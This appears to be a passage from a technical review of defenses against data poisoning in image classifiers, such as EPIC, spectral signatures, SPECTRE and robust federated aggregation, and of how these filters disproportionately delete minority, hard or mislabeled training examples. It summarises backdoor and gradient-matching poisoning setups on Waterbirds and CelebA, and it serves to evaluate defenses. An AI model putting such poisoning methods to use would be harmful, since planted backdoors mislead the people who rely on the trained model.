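One dataset was Waterbirds. With the backdoor poison included, it contains 72.0% landbirds on land, 22.0% waterbirds on water, 3.8% landbirds on water and 1.2% waterbirds on land. The smallest group has fewer than 60 images. The other dataset was a random 10% of CelebA, about 16,300 face photographs. Its smallest group, blond men, makes up 0.9% of the sample, or about 150 photographs.

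On Waterbirds, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested three attacks:

- The backdoor attack added landbirds with a white square in the corner and the label "waterbird". These made up 1% of the data.
- The subpopulation attack, which needs no trigger, also gave landbirds the label "waterbird". These made up 2% of the data.
- Gradient matching slightly altered pictures of waterbirds on land, so that the model would mistake five chosen landbirds for waterbirds. The altered pictures made up 1% of the data.

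They tested only the backdoor attack on CelebA. They ran every experiment three times, each time starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

In all four experiments, the share of the poison that EPIC had removed after each round stayed close to the share it had removed of the smallest group. EPIC eventually deleted most of both, and almost all of the poison in some experiments. It deleted the large groups much more slowly, and landbirds on water at a rate in between.

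The match is least surprising for gradient matching, where the poisons were slightly altered pictures of waterbirds on land. If the altered pictures replaced the originals, that experiment also had only about ten clean pictures of waterbirds on land, because the attack needed about 48 from a group of fewer than 60.

The backdoor experiment is better evidence. Its poisons were mislabeled images of landbirds with a white square added. They look quite different from genuine images of waterbirds on land, but EPIC deleted both at similar rates.

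### The same filter with minorities protected

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared three versions of EPIC to find out whether these deletions affected the model. The first never deleted images from the underrepresented groups, the second was EPIC as designed, and the third deleted those images as early as possible. This table gives worst-group accuracy for each version, in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. The last column gives the range of overall accuracy across the three versions.

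| Dataset and attack | Minorities protected | EPIC as designed | Minorities deleted early | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 55.8 ± 6.0 | 50.7 ± 6.9 | 94.3–95.5 |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1 ± 3.0 | 55.3 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 7.3 | 93.9–94.6 |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2 ± 2.0 | 43.5 ± 7.8 | 44.3 ± 8.3 | 94.6–95.8 |
| CelebA (10%), backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 1.1 | 93.7–94.0 |

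The largest effect was on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with EPIC as designed. That is 14.3 points lower than with minorities protected, and worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Overall accuracy was 94.0% with EPIC as designed and 93.9% with minorities protected, so someone who checked only that figure would have seen no harm. If blond men, the worst group, make up 0.9% of the test pictures as they do of the training pictures, losing 14.3 points on them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.13 points.

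### Reasons for caution

The Waterbirds results are noisy. With three runs per version, the standard error of the gap between two averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/3), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. For the backdoor attack on Waterbirds, the gap is 3.2 points with a standard error of 3.8, so chance could easily explain it. The gaps for the other two attacks on Waterbirds are about 1.5 times their standard errors. Only the CelebA gap, at 4.5 times its standard error, is clearly larger than the noise. The order is reversed under gradient matching, where deleting minorities early gave slightly higher accuracy than EPIC as designed, but the 0.8-point difference is tiny compared with the spread.

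The consistent direction of the gaps is more convincing than most of the individual results. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested the backdoor attack with 0.5% and 2% poison on Waterbirds, and with larger samples of CelebA. In all nine settings, including these, protecting minorities gave higher worst-group accuracy than unmodified EPIC, by 0.3 to 14.3 points.

The largest gap came from the smallest CelebA sample, however, and it shrank steadily as the dataset grew:

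| Share of CelebA | Blond men (approx.) | Minorities protected | EPIC as designed | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 150 | 54.8% | 40.5% | 14.3 |
| 20% | 300 | 52.3% | 43.1% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 700 | 50.3% | 46.4% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 1,500 | 45.9% | 43.6% | 2.3 |

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues describe the gap as persistent and don't discuss why it shrank. Of the 12-point reduction, about 9 points came from lower accuracy in the protected version and only 3 from higher accuracy with EPIC as designed. The filter may do less harm to a group with more members, but that explains only part of the change.

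*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) also found that group size matters. Its filter has a different purpose: it deletes unusual examples to make it harder to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. The filter's unequal effect on minority groups was mild when the groups were large enough or the filter removed relatively few examples.

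More seriously, the main experiments include no model trained without a filter. The protected version is not a substitute, because it still deletes images from the large groups. If EPIC deleted 30% of everything except the waterbirds on land, their share of the data would rise from 1.2% to 1.7%, which might improve accuracy on them. The gap between the protected version and EPIC as designed could therefore overstate how much EPIC harms this group compared with using no filter.

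Ordinary training already does badly on blond men. In an appendix, training on the full CelebA dataset with no filter and between 0.05% and 2% poison from a subpopulation attack gave worst-group accuracies of 41.1% to 47.2%. EPIC as designed reached 43.6% on the same dataset with a backdoor attack. The comparison is partial because the attacks differ and the training settings may too, but it gives no sign that EPIC lowered worst-group accuracy.

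The way Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues selected models could also hide some of the harm. For each run on Waterbirds and CelebA, they kept the version of the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. EPIC deletes images gradually, so this could favor a version from before most of the deletions. A defender who doesn't know the groups couldn't select a model this way and might end up with one with lower worst-group accuracy.

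The experiments also show little about how much protection the defender gained in return. The backdoor succeeded at most 0.3% of the time in all three versions, which Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues take as a sign that EPIC worked. But in their tests of Just Train Twice, the same kind of backdoor succeeded only 0.3% to 0.5% of the time when the poison stayed in the training data without being repeated. Those models had different training settings, so EPIC may still have helped, or the attack may have been too weak to need a filter. Gradient matching succeeded 13.3% of the time in every version, which is 2 of the 15 targets over three runs.

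### A defense that checks inputs after training

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested STRIP, which looks for unusually stable predictions, on images given to a model after training instead of on the training data. The model was trained with Just Train Twice on backdoored Waterbirds. At every cutoff they tried, STRIP could not flag images with the trigger without also flagging clean ones.

This result is weaker evidence of harm to minorities in particular. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that the strong regularization (limits on how closely a model fits its training data) in Just Train Twice lowers the model's confidence on every kind of image, so STRIP has little basis for telling them apart. The attack's limited success may also have contributed. The trigger changed the model's prediction only about 20% of the time, so most images with the trigger may not have produced the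 confident predictions that STRIP uses to detect them.

### Defenses that combine updates from many clients

In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals or phones, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client trains on its own examples and sends an update, the resulting change in the model's parameters, to a server, which usually averages the updates. Because the server never receives the examples, it can't delete suspicious ones and can only limit the influence of suspicious updates.

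Two common methods work on each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values the clients send. The trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

Suppose ten clients send changes to a parameter that links a land background to the label "landbird". Nine have ordinary data and send values close to +0.10. The tenth has many waterbirds on land and sends −0.80. The ordinary average is +0.01, so the tenth client almost cancels the others. The median and the trimmed mean, which drops the two highest and two lowest values, are both about +0.10, so with either one the tenth client's data has almost no effect on this parameter. The defense should have this effect if an attacker sent the −0.80, but the server would receive the same number from an attacker as from an honest client with unusual data.

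Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested both methods with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They also tested SparseFed, which applies only the largest changes in the combined update, here to fewer than 5% of the parameters. Unlike the main EPIC experiments, these tests included an undefended model for comparison. In most tests, every client's data had the same mix of groups on average, but in one, only 10% of the clients had any examples from the underrepresented groups. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary averaging. Momentum carries part of each update over to the next.

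| Defense | Who has minority data | Worst-group loss | Overall loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Median | spread evenly | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | spread evenly | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed, no momentum | spread evenly | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed, momentum | spread evenly | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed, momentum | 10% of clients | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

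The result is clearest for the median, which lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 24 points but barely changed overall accuracy. The other defenses lowered overall accuracy by more than 10 points, so they damaged the model more generally. SparseFed's results varied so much between runs that the difference between its rows means little.

Minorities lost out even when every client had the same mix on average, because a very small group can't reach every client. If 57 examples of waterbirds on land were divided at random among 100 clients, about 56 clients would get none. Most updates would then come from clients with no examples of these birds to learn from.

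The trimmed mean did more harm than the median, which is harder to explain. With ten clients, the trimmed mean averages six values for each parameter, while the median uses only the middle two, so the trimmed mean should stay closer to the ordinary average and do less harm. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues don't comment on this.

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues, who showed that common defenses can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly from minority groups.

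Large clients can lose influence too. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight ways of combining updates on three medical datasets, each divided among four or six real hospitals or regions. When every client had equal weight, the median, the trimmed mean and similar methods gave the least influence to whichever client sent the most unusual updates. On heart disease data, that was a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, 6% of the total. On breast cancer and skin lesion data, the larger institutions tended to lose influence.

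Weighting clients in proportion to their data can create a different problem. A weighted median is the value with half of the total weight on either side, so a client with more than half of the weight always determines it. In the skin lesion dataset, one center has 53.4% of the training images, and Malkani found that this center alone determined the result even without an attack. The other five centers had no influence, however common or rare their data.

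Attempts to make federated learning fairer can also make honest clients look suspicious. One approach enlarges the updates of clients for which the model does badly. If client *i* has loss *Fᵢ* and would normally send the update *Δᵢ*, it instead sends

*uᵢ* = *Fᵢ*^*q* · *Δᵢ*

where *q* sets the strength of the correction. With *q* = 1, a client with a loss of 2.0 multiplies its update by ten times as much as a client with a loss of 0.2. An attacker might also send a very large update to gain influence. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the server can't tell these cases apart from the size of the update alone.

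### Measuring bias in other defenses

Other defenses appear to have the same problem. Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, evaluated several poisoning defenses for security and unequal treatment of subpopulations. They concluded that many of the defenses increased robustness but reduced fairness, and recommended including their fairness measure in standard evaluations. A 2023 version of the paper reached the same conclusion.

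Measuring unequal treatment usually requires group labels, which many datasets don't have. Armory's *Poisoning* (2022), part of the documentation for a toolkit that tests defenses, describes a substitute. A separate, already trained network computes a representation of each example. The toolkit then divides each class into typical and atypical examples using silhouette scores, which are also used in activation clustering.

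The "filter bias" for a class is the difference between the removal rates for its typical and atypical examples. If a filter deletes 96 of 4,800 typical examples and 40 of 200 atypical ones, the rates are 2% and 20%, so the filter bias is 18 percentage points. "Model bias" is the difference in the model's accuracy between the same two groups. Comparing the two biases would help show whether the deletions affected the model.

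One limit of this method is that the atypical part of a class may consist of blurred photographs instead of a recognizable minority. Defenders should also leave poison out of the calculation, because it may fall mostly in the atypical part, and counting it would then make a perfect filter look biased.

Armory also compares whole classes, by checking whether a filter's false positives are spread across classes in the same proportions as the clean data. If *p(Cᵢ)* is the share of false positives in class *i* and *q(Cᵢ)* is that class's share of the clean data, the difference between the two distributions is

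KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σᵢ *p(Cᵢ)* log(*p(Cᵢ)*/*q(Cᵢ)*)

The documentation defines the score as e^KL and gives its range as 0 to 1, where 1 means identical proportions. Since KL is never negative, that range requires e^(−KL). With the minus sign, a filter whose false positives all came from one of ten equal classes would score 0.1.

### Ordinary data cleaning

Research on data cleaning offers a useful comparison, though it doesn't involve attackers. *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2023) studied programs that look for ordinary errors in tables of personal data. It used five datasets on income, credit and heart disease, and compared groups by sex, race or age. It treated women, people who aren't white, and people aged 30 or younger as the disadvantaged groups.

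The programs often flagged the groups at different rates, but the same groups didn't always have the higher rate. Missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons, while suspected label errors were more common in the privileged group in four of six. The results for outliers were mixed and depended on the detection rule. Guha and colleagues had no verified records to check against, so they couldn't tell how many of the flagged entries were wrong.

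These results are a reason not to treat every disadvantaged group as a statistical minority. Women, for example, may make up half of a dataset and have typical records, so a filter that deletes rare combinations, such as blond men in CelebA, will not necessarily delete more women than men.

Guha and colleagues then trained and evaluated 26,400 models to see what automated repairs did to fairness. The programs replaced outliers with a typical value such as the column's average, filled in missing values and reversed suspect labels. The researchers measured fairness in two ways. Equal opportunity compares recall between groups, which here means the share of people who qualify for a good outcome and receive a positive prediction. Predictive parity compares precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Across both measures, the effects of cleaning were:

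| Type of repair | Fairness worse | No significant change | Fairness better |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing values | 23.6% | 59.3% | 17.1% |
| Outliers | 19.6% | 72.2% | 8.2% |
| Suspected label errors | 33.3% | 42.9% | 23.8% |

The percentages are shares of the tested combinations of dataset, model, method and fairness measure. Most repairs made no significant difference to fairness, but those that did worsened it more often than they improved it. Here too, better accuracy did not reliably mean better fairness. Repairing suspected label errors improved accuracy in 90.5% of combinations, but in 31.0% of all combinations it both improved accuracy and worsened fairness.

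The effect of cleaning also depended on the fairness measure. Cleaning worsened equal opportunity in 32.7% of combinations and improved it in 7.5%, but it worsened predictive parity in 11% and improved it in 16.9%. A poison filter could likewise look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

Most of these repairs change records instead of deleting them, so the results don't apply directly to poison filters. The missing-value tests are the most relevant, because the comparison models were trained after deleting every incomplete record. Filling in the gaps instead worsened fairness somewhat more often than it improved it. Deletion was therefore sometimes the fairer choice, even though incomplete records were more common among disadvantaged groups in most comparisons.

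## What is lost when hard and mislabeled examples are deleted

Many of the unpoisoned examples that filters delete don't belong to a recognizable group. Some are hard examples, like a truck half hidden by a tree, and others have the wrong label. Deleting one matters if the model couldn't have learned the same thing from the rest of the data.

### Why a single example can matter

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the main theory of when deleting hard examples reduces accuracy. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few of them common and many rare. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species, some close up, some in foliage and some against the sky. In a dataset with such a long tail, many subpopulations appear only once. If a model can't work out the label of that single example from the rest of the data, it has to memorize the label, and it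 will then probably label similar test images correctly too.

Feldman defines the memorization score of example *i*, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

mem(*i*) = Pr[a model trained on all the data predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on everything except *i* predicts yᵢ for xᵢ]

The probabilities cover the randomness in training. Suppose a researcher trains 100 models with each of these examples and 100 without it:

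| Example | Models that predict its label, trained with it | Trained without it | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary truck | 100 | 99 | 0.01 |
| Truck half hidden by a tree | 95 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Cat labeled "dog" | 90 | 2 | 0.88 |

The hidden truck and the mislabeled cat both have high scores, so a high score shows that a model had to memorize an example but not whether memorizing it was useful.

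To find the cost of getting a one-off example wrong, Feldman calculates how common its subpopulation is likely to be. If α is the frequency of a subpopulation, the chance that it appears exactly once among *n* examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging α with those weights gives

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

He works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples (8,500) are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. Getting one of them wrong would add about 0.1 errors on a test set of 10,000 images, too few to notice, but getting all 8,500 wrong would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

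Some one-off examples come from subpopulations that will turn up again, and others are outliers that the model may never need. Feldman argues that one example isn't enough to tell which is which, so a learner has to memorize both kinds to do well. A filter has the same problem in selecting what to delete. A review of this research, *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (2023), notes that models probably memorize all examples from the tail, but that only some of these significantly affect any test example.

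The harm also depends on what else the filter deletes. In Feldman's numerical example, a subpopulation that appears twice has an expected frequency of about 1.09/50,000. If one example is enough to learn it, deleting one of the two does no harm, but deleting both does more than twice as much harm as deleting a typical one-off example. Memorization scores can miss such pairs. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that two similar images, unlike anything else in the data, won't score highly even if the model memorizes both, because each makes the other predictable. Filters that look for small, distinct groups could well delete both.

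### Removing memorized examples from real datasets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Because retraining without each example in turn would take millions of training runs, they trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models that had seen a given example with those that had not. They used the same models to measure the influence of each training image on each test image, which is how much more often models got the test image right if they had seen the training image.

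About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included outliers and labeling errors. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy ones that the model doesn't need.

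They then looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Models trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

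MNIST has few such pairs because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the pairs, which were at most 2% of the data. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of that loss came from the 888 test images that depended on the removed images, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

Part of this effect comes from how researchers collected CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicates. When influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photos. Memorizing such images helps a model on this test set but might not help it in use. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different series.

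As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on each subset. Just 38 images had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The fully trained network had already placed memorized images close to others with the same label. Filters that use representations, such as Deep k-NN, may therefore keep more hard examples if they run after long training, but they might also keep poison that the network has memorized.

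### When memorization helps and when it doesn't

Newer work suggests that a rare example can help a model with more than similar examples. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the values of three symbols shown together. Most of the symbols were handwritten digits, but ten were characters that each appeared only once in training. The test combined two of these characters, which had never appeared together in training. Networks that processed each symbol separately had test losses of 0.14 to 0.18 if they memorized the training data, and 0.64 to 2.87 if strong regularization prevented it. A network that processed all three symbols together failed either way, with a loss of about 23. The experiment used small networks and an artificial task, and regularization may have done harm besides preventing memorization.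 But it shows how deleting one picture of a rare object could also affect a model's performance on scenes that combine the object with something else.

Other work limits the theory. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, prove that for several simple classification problems, a learner must memorize less as the number of examples grows. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how well some of the theoretical settings match typical datasets.

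Becker and colleagues tested the effect of memorization by suppressing it. They gave each training image a random tag and added a part to the network to predict the tag. Because the tags were unrelated to the images' content, the network could predict them only by memorizing specific images. They then penalized the rest of the network when the tags could be predicted. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% on the full ImageNet dataset. It fell on CIFAR-100, though by less when they replaced the test images that duplicated training images.

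One study suggests that memorization is useful where data is scarce. Suppressing memorization no longer helped when the researchers trained on smaller parts of ImageNet. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

The ImageNet gain is consistent with Feldman and Zhang's finding that removing memorized images hurts accuracy. Deleting an image prevents a network from learning anything from it, while a network that can't memorize the image can still learn what it has in common with others. The two measures of memorization also had a correlation of only 0.08 on CIFAR-100. Feldman's score is more relevant for judging deletions because it compares training with and without the example.

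### Evidence from data pruning

Data pruning deletes training examples to reduce the compute needed for training. Two common pruning scores are EL2N, which measures how wrong the model is about an example, and GraNd, which measures how large the example's gradient is. Loss-based and gradient-based poison filters use similar signals, but they delete the examples that these pruning methods keep as the most useful.

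Pruning can also hurt some classes much more than others. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several pruning methods. Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy with one network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, but its worst-class accuracy was very poor. When it kept only 10% of CIFAR-100, it deleted some classes entirely, and it tended to cut most from the classes that were already hardest. *UNSEEN* (2025) found that with a standard pruning score, differences in accuracy between classes grew rapidly as more data was pruned.

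Vysogorets and colleagues use a simple model to show why the balance between classes matters. Two equally large classes lie along a line. The easy class is centered at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class is centered at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The cutoff with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. Keeping twice as many examples from the hard class as from the easy one moves the cutoff to a point where both error rates are 9.1%, which raises the average error from about 8.5% to 9.1%. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) describes a similar conflict between overall accuracy and average accuracy per class on imbalanced data.

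Removing data from large groups can even help small ones. *RCAP* (2026) takes class into account when pruning and keeps most or all of the minority examples. On ImageNet, Waterbirds and CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was higher than with the full dataset, even after it removed 90% of the data. The same effect may explain part of the gain from protecting minorities in the EPIC experiments.

### When deleting a mislabeled example helps

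If a dataset contains thousands of correctly labeled cats, a model learns nothing useful from one cat labeled "dog", and deleting that example should help slightly. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that deleting suspected errors can help even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often do more harm than the extra data does good.

The case for keeping an image is weaker when its label is ambiguous. In Feldman's theory, not fitting a one-off example increases a model's expected error. When the label is uncertain, he multiplies that increase by κ, the margin by which the given label is more probable than any other. If a blurred animal labeled "cat" is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, then κ is 0.2, and losing the image adds a fifth as much error as losing one with a certain label.

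Mislabeled images are harder to deal with when they are rare. If the only photograph of an uncommon dog breed is labeled "wolf", keeping it teaches the model a mistake about the breed, but deleting it leaves the model with no picture of the breed. Only correcting the label would let the model learn accurately about the breed from the photograph.

In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a method for finding wrong labels from a network's scores during training. At each pass through the data, it takes the network's raw score for an example's given label and subtracts the highest score for any other label. This difference is the margin, and its average over training is the area under the margin. For a bird labeled "dog", the correctly labeled birds push the network toward "bird" for most of training, so the average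 is usually very negative. A hard but correctly labeled dog may start with a negative margin, but other dogs help to raise it.

To choose a cutoff, the method moves a random sample of training images into an extra class. The network can fit these labels only by memorizing them, so their margins roughly match those of mislabeled examples. The method then flags every remaining example whose score is no higher than the 99th percentile of the relabeled sample. When many labels were wrong at random, its precision and recall were consistently at least 90%. Every method tested had the most difficulty with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet when few labels were wrong.

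Pleiss and colleagues also deleted the flagged images from datasets to which they had added no errors, then retrained:

| Dataset | Images removed | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVision50 (labels from web searches) | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

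In tests of different cutoffs on CIFAR-100, deleting the lowest-ranked images reduced the error at first, and the error was lowest close to the method's own cutoff. Deleting images at random always raised the error.

Some of the deleted images probably had correct labels. When 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels were random, a model trained after this filtering had an error of 34.5%, compared with 35.5% for a model trained on exactly the correctly labeled images. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that their method also removes ambiguous images from the original dataset, which seems to have helped here. They don't report removals by class, so the method might still have removed a larger share of the rare kinds of image.

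The method works less well when the errors follow a pattern. In one test, every wrong label was the next class in a fixed order, so all mislabeled birds might be labeled as dogs. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, filtering cut the error from 23.7% to 10.3%. With 40% wrong, it cut the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, because the network had learned the pattern and the wrong labels no longer stood out. Attackers also tend to mislabel one class as another specific class, although they usually control a much smaller share of a class.

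### Telling noisy examples from atypical ones

Extra information should help a model learn an unusual example, but not one whose label is random. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, used this idea to separate the two kinds of example. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images were atypical, 20% had shuffled labels and 60% were typical. During training, they ranked the images by the probability the model assigned to each image's label.

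With ordinary training, atypical and noisy images overlapped heavily, and by the end the ranking did not separate them. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images separated them much better, because the atypical images rose in the ranking while the noisy ones stayed near the bottom. Late in training, the model began to memorize the noisy images and some overlap returned. The best separation came from altering every image for three passes, then altering only the 20% with the lowest probabilities.

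D'souza and colleagues show this separation in plots but don't report detection rates. Their atypical images also represent rare data imperfectly. In one version of each dataset, the atypical images were ordinary ones that appeared once, while typical images appeared twice. In the other, they were the images least consistent with the rest of the data, and some of these could have been mislabeled.

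Later methods also follow examples through training. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) measures how soon a model forgets an example when training continues on a second set of data, and reports that this can help distinguish rare, mislabeled and complex examples. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that a model trained on skin-lesion photographs could remain just as uncertain about a hard, correctly labeled mole as about a mole mislabeled as melanoma. Comparing the model's predictions with the given labels throughout training worked better. The predictions usually matched the labels of easy images, sometimes matched those of hard images, and persistently disagreed with those of mislabeled images.

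A model and a label can also persistently disagree because the model is too simple. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) warns that one of its methods uses a linear model, which will flag correct labels if the pattern behind them isn't linear. The paper found that flagged apps contradicted the pattern in the test data, but it could not recommend deleting or relabeling them to improve predictions.

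These methods look for labels that the rest of the data contradicts. A model can learn a consistent trigger, so poisoned examples that contain one might behave more like atypical data than like random errors. Flips and crops that help the model learn rare images could then also help it learn the trigger.

### Why a count of clean removals doesn't measure the harm

Results from CIFAR-100 show how much the cost of a deletion can vary. Feldman and Zhang's random subsets, which left out 30% of the data, also show the effect of deleting images at random:

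| Images removed from CIFAR-100 | Share of training data | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-influence images (Feldman and Zhang) | at most 2% | −2.5 |
| Random images (Feldman and Zhang) | 30% | −3.8 |
| Lowest area under the margin (Pleiss and colleagues) | 13% | +1.2 |
| Images flagged by INCV (Pleiss and colleagues) | 27% | −5.2 |

In the first two rows, which use the same kind of network, deleting high-influence images lowered accuracy about ten times as much per image as deleting random ones. The last two rows use a smaller network. INCV, a filter that finds label errors by cross-validation, also trains its final model differently, so deletion may not explain all of its drop in accuracy. Pleiss and colleagues think it wrongly flags hard, useful images as mislabeled.

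A poison filter with a false positive rate of 2% could reduce accuracy by almost nothing or by several points, depending on which unpoisoned examples it deletes. Deleting 5,000 redundant images may do less harm than deleting 500 irreplaceable ones, and deleting mislabeled examples may improve the model. A rise in accuracy after filtering therefore doesn't prove that the filter caught poison.

Feldman and Zhang published their influence scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so researchers could check how many high-influence images a poison filter deletes. On CIFAR-100, removing those images accounted for nearly all of the loss in accuracy, so counting them would probably predict harm better than counting all the clean images a filter deletes. The count would still understate the harm when a filter deletes a whole group of similar images, because each image's score was estimated with most of the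 others still in the training set.

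## How the removal threshold trades missed poison against lost data

Whatever method a filter uses to rank examples, the defender has to decide how far down the ranking to delete. Deleting more usually catches more poison but also removes more clean data.

### Guessing how much poison there is

To set the removal threshold for spectral signatures, the defender guesses an upper bound, ε, on the poisoned share of a class. Tran and colleagues' algorithm then deletes the top-scoring 1.5ε of every class. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 5,000 examples, one class contains 250 poisons, and the defender correctly sets ε at 5%. The filter deletes 375 examples from each class, or 3,750 in all. At most 250 of these are poisons, so at least 3,500 are clean and removal precision is at most 6.7%.

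The nine classes that the attacker did not poison lose the most clean examples, 7.5% of each class. If the filter ranks the poisoned examples first, the poisoned class loses only 125 of its 4,750 clean examples, or 2.6%.

Other guesses for the same dataset give these results:

| Assumed ε | Deleted per class | Deleted in all | Best possible recall | Fewest clean examples lost | Best possible precision |
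|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 150 | 1,500 | 60% | 1,350 | 10.0% |
| 5% (correct) | 375 | 3,750 | 100% | 3,500 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 750 | 7,500 | 100% | 7,250 | 3.3% |
| 20% | 1,500 | 15,000 | 100% | 14,750 | 1.7% |

If the guess is too low, the filter can't catch all the poison, however good its scores are. The factor of 1.5 gives some protection, since a guess of 3.4% would still let the filter remove enough examples to cover all 250 poisons. If the guess is too high, the only harm is that the filter removes more clean data, so a defender who is more worried about the attack than about losing data has a reason to guess high.

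Most of the loss comes from deleting examples in every class. Hayase and colleagues' SPECTRE avoids this by identifying the class that looks most poisoned and deleting only from it. In the example above, this would reduce the smallest possible loss of clean examples from 3,500 to 125. SPECTRE picked the right class in every test where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time.

But the method always picks exactly one class, so it would miss part of an attack on two classes and would still pick a class if the dataset contained no poison. The tests also used CIFAR-10, where classes are equal in size. In other data, a class with a small, distinct group of clean examples might look more poisoned than the real target.

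SPECTRE also deletes 1.5 times as many examples as the assumed number of poisons. In three tests, deleting only as many examples as there were poisons removed nearly all the poison it would ever find. The extra 50% therefore removed mostly clean data, though it would still help a defender who underestimated the number of poisons.

### When a larger budget doesn't help

A good guess isn't enough if the scores don't pick out the poison. Hayase and colleagues tested the older spectral filter with a budget based on the true number of poisons, and deleted only from the target class. These are the results for a trigger that changes one pixel:

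| Poisons planted | Images deleted | Poisons among them | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filtered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 750 | 471 | 94.2% | 0.4% |
| 250 | 375 | 103 | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| 125 | about 188 | 0 | 62.7% | 83.4% |
| 62 | 93 | 0 | 33.1% | 51.9% |
| 31 | about 46 | 0 | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The filter failed when there were between about 64 and 256 poisons, because these were too few to determine the direction it checks. It caught none of the 125 poisons, while deleting 188 images at random would have caught four or five. If the filter had deleted twice as many images, the extra ones would probably have been mostly clean.

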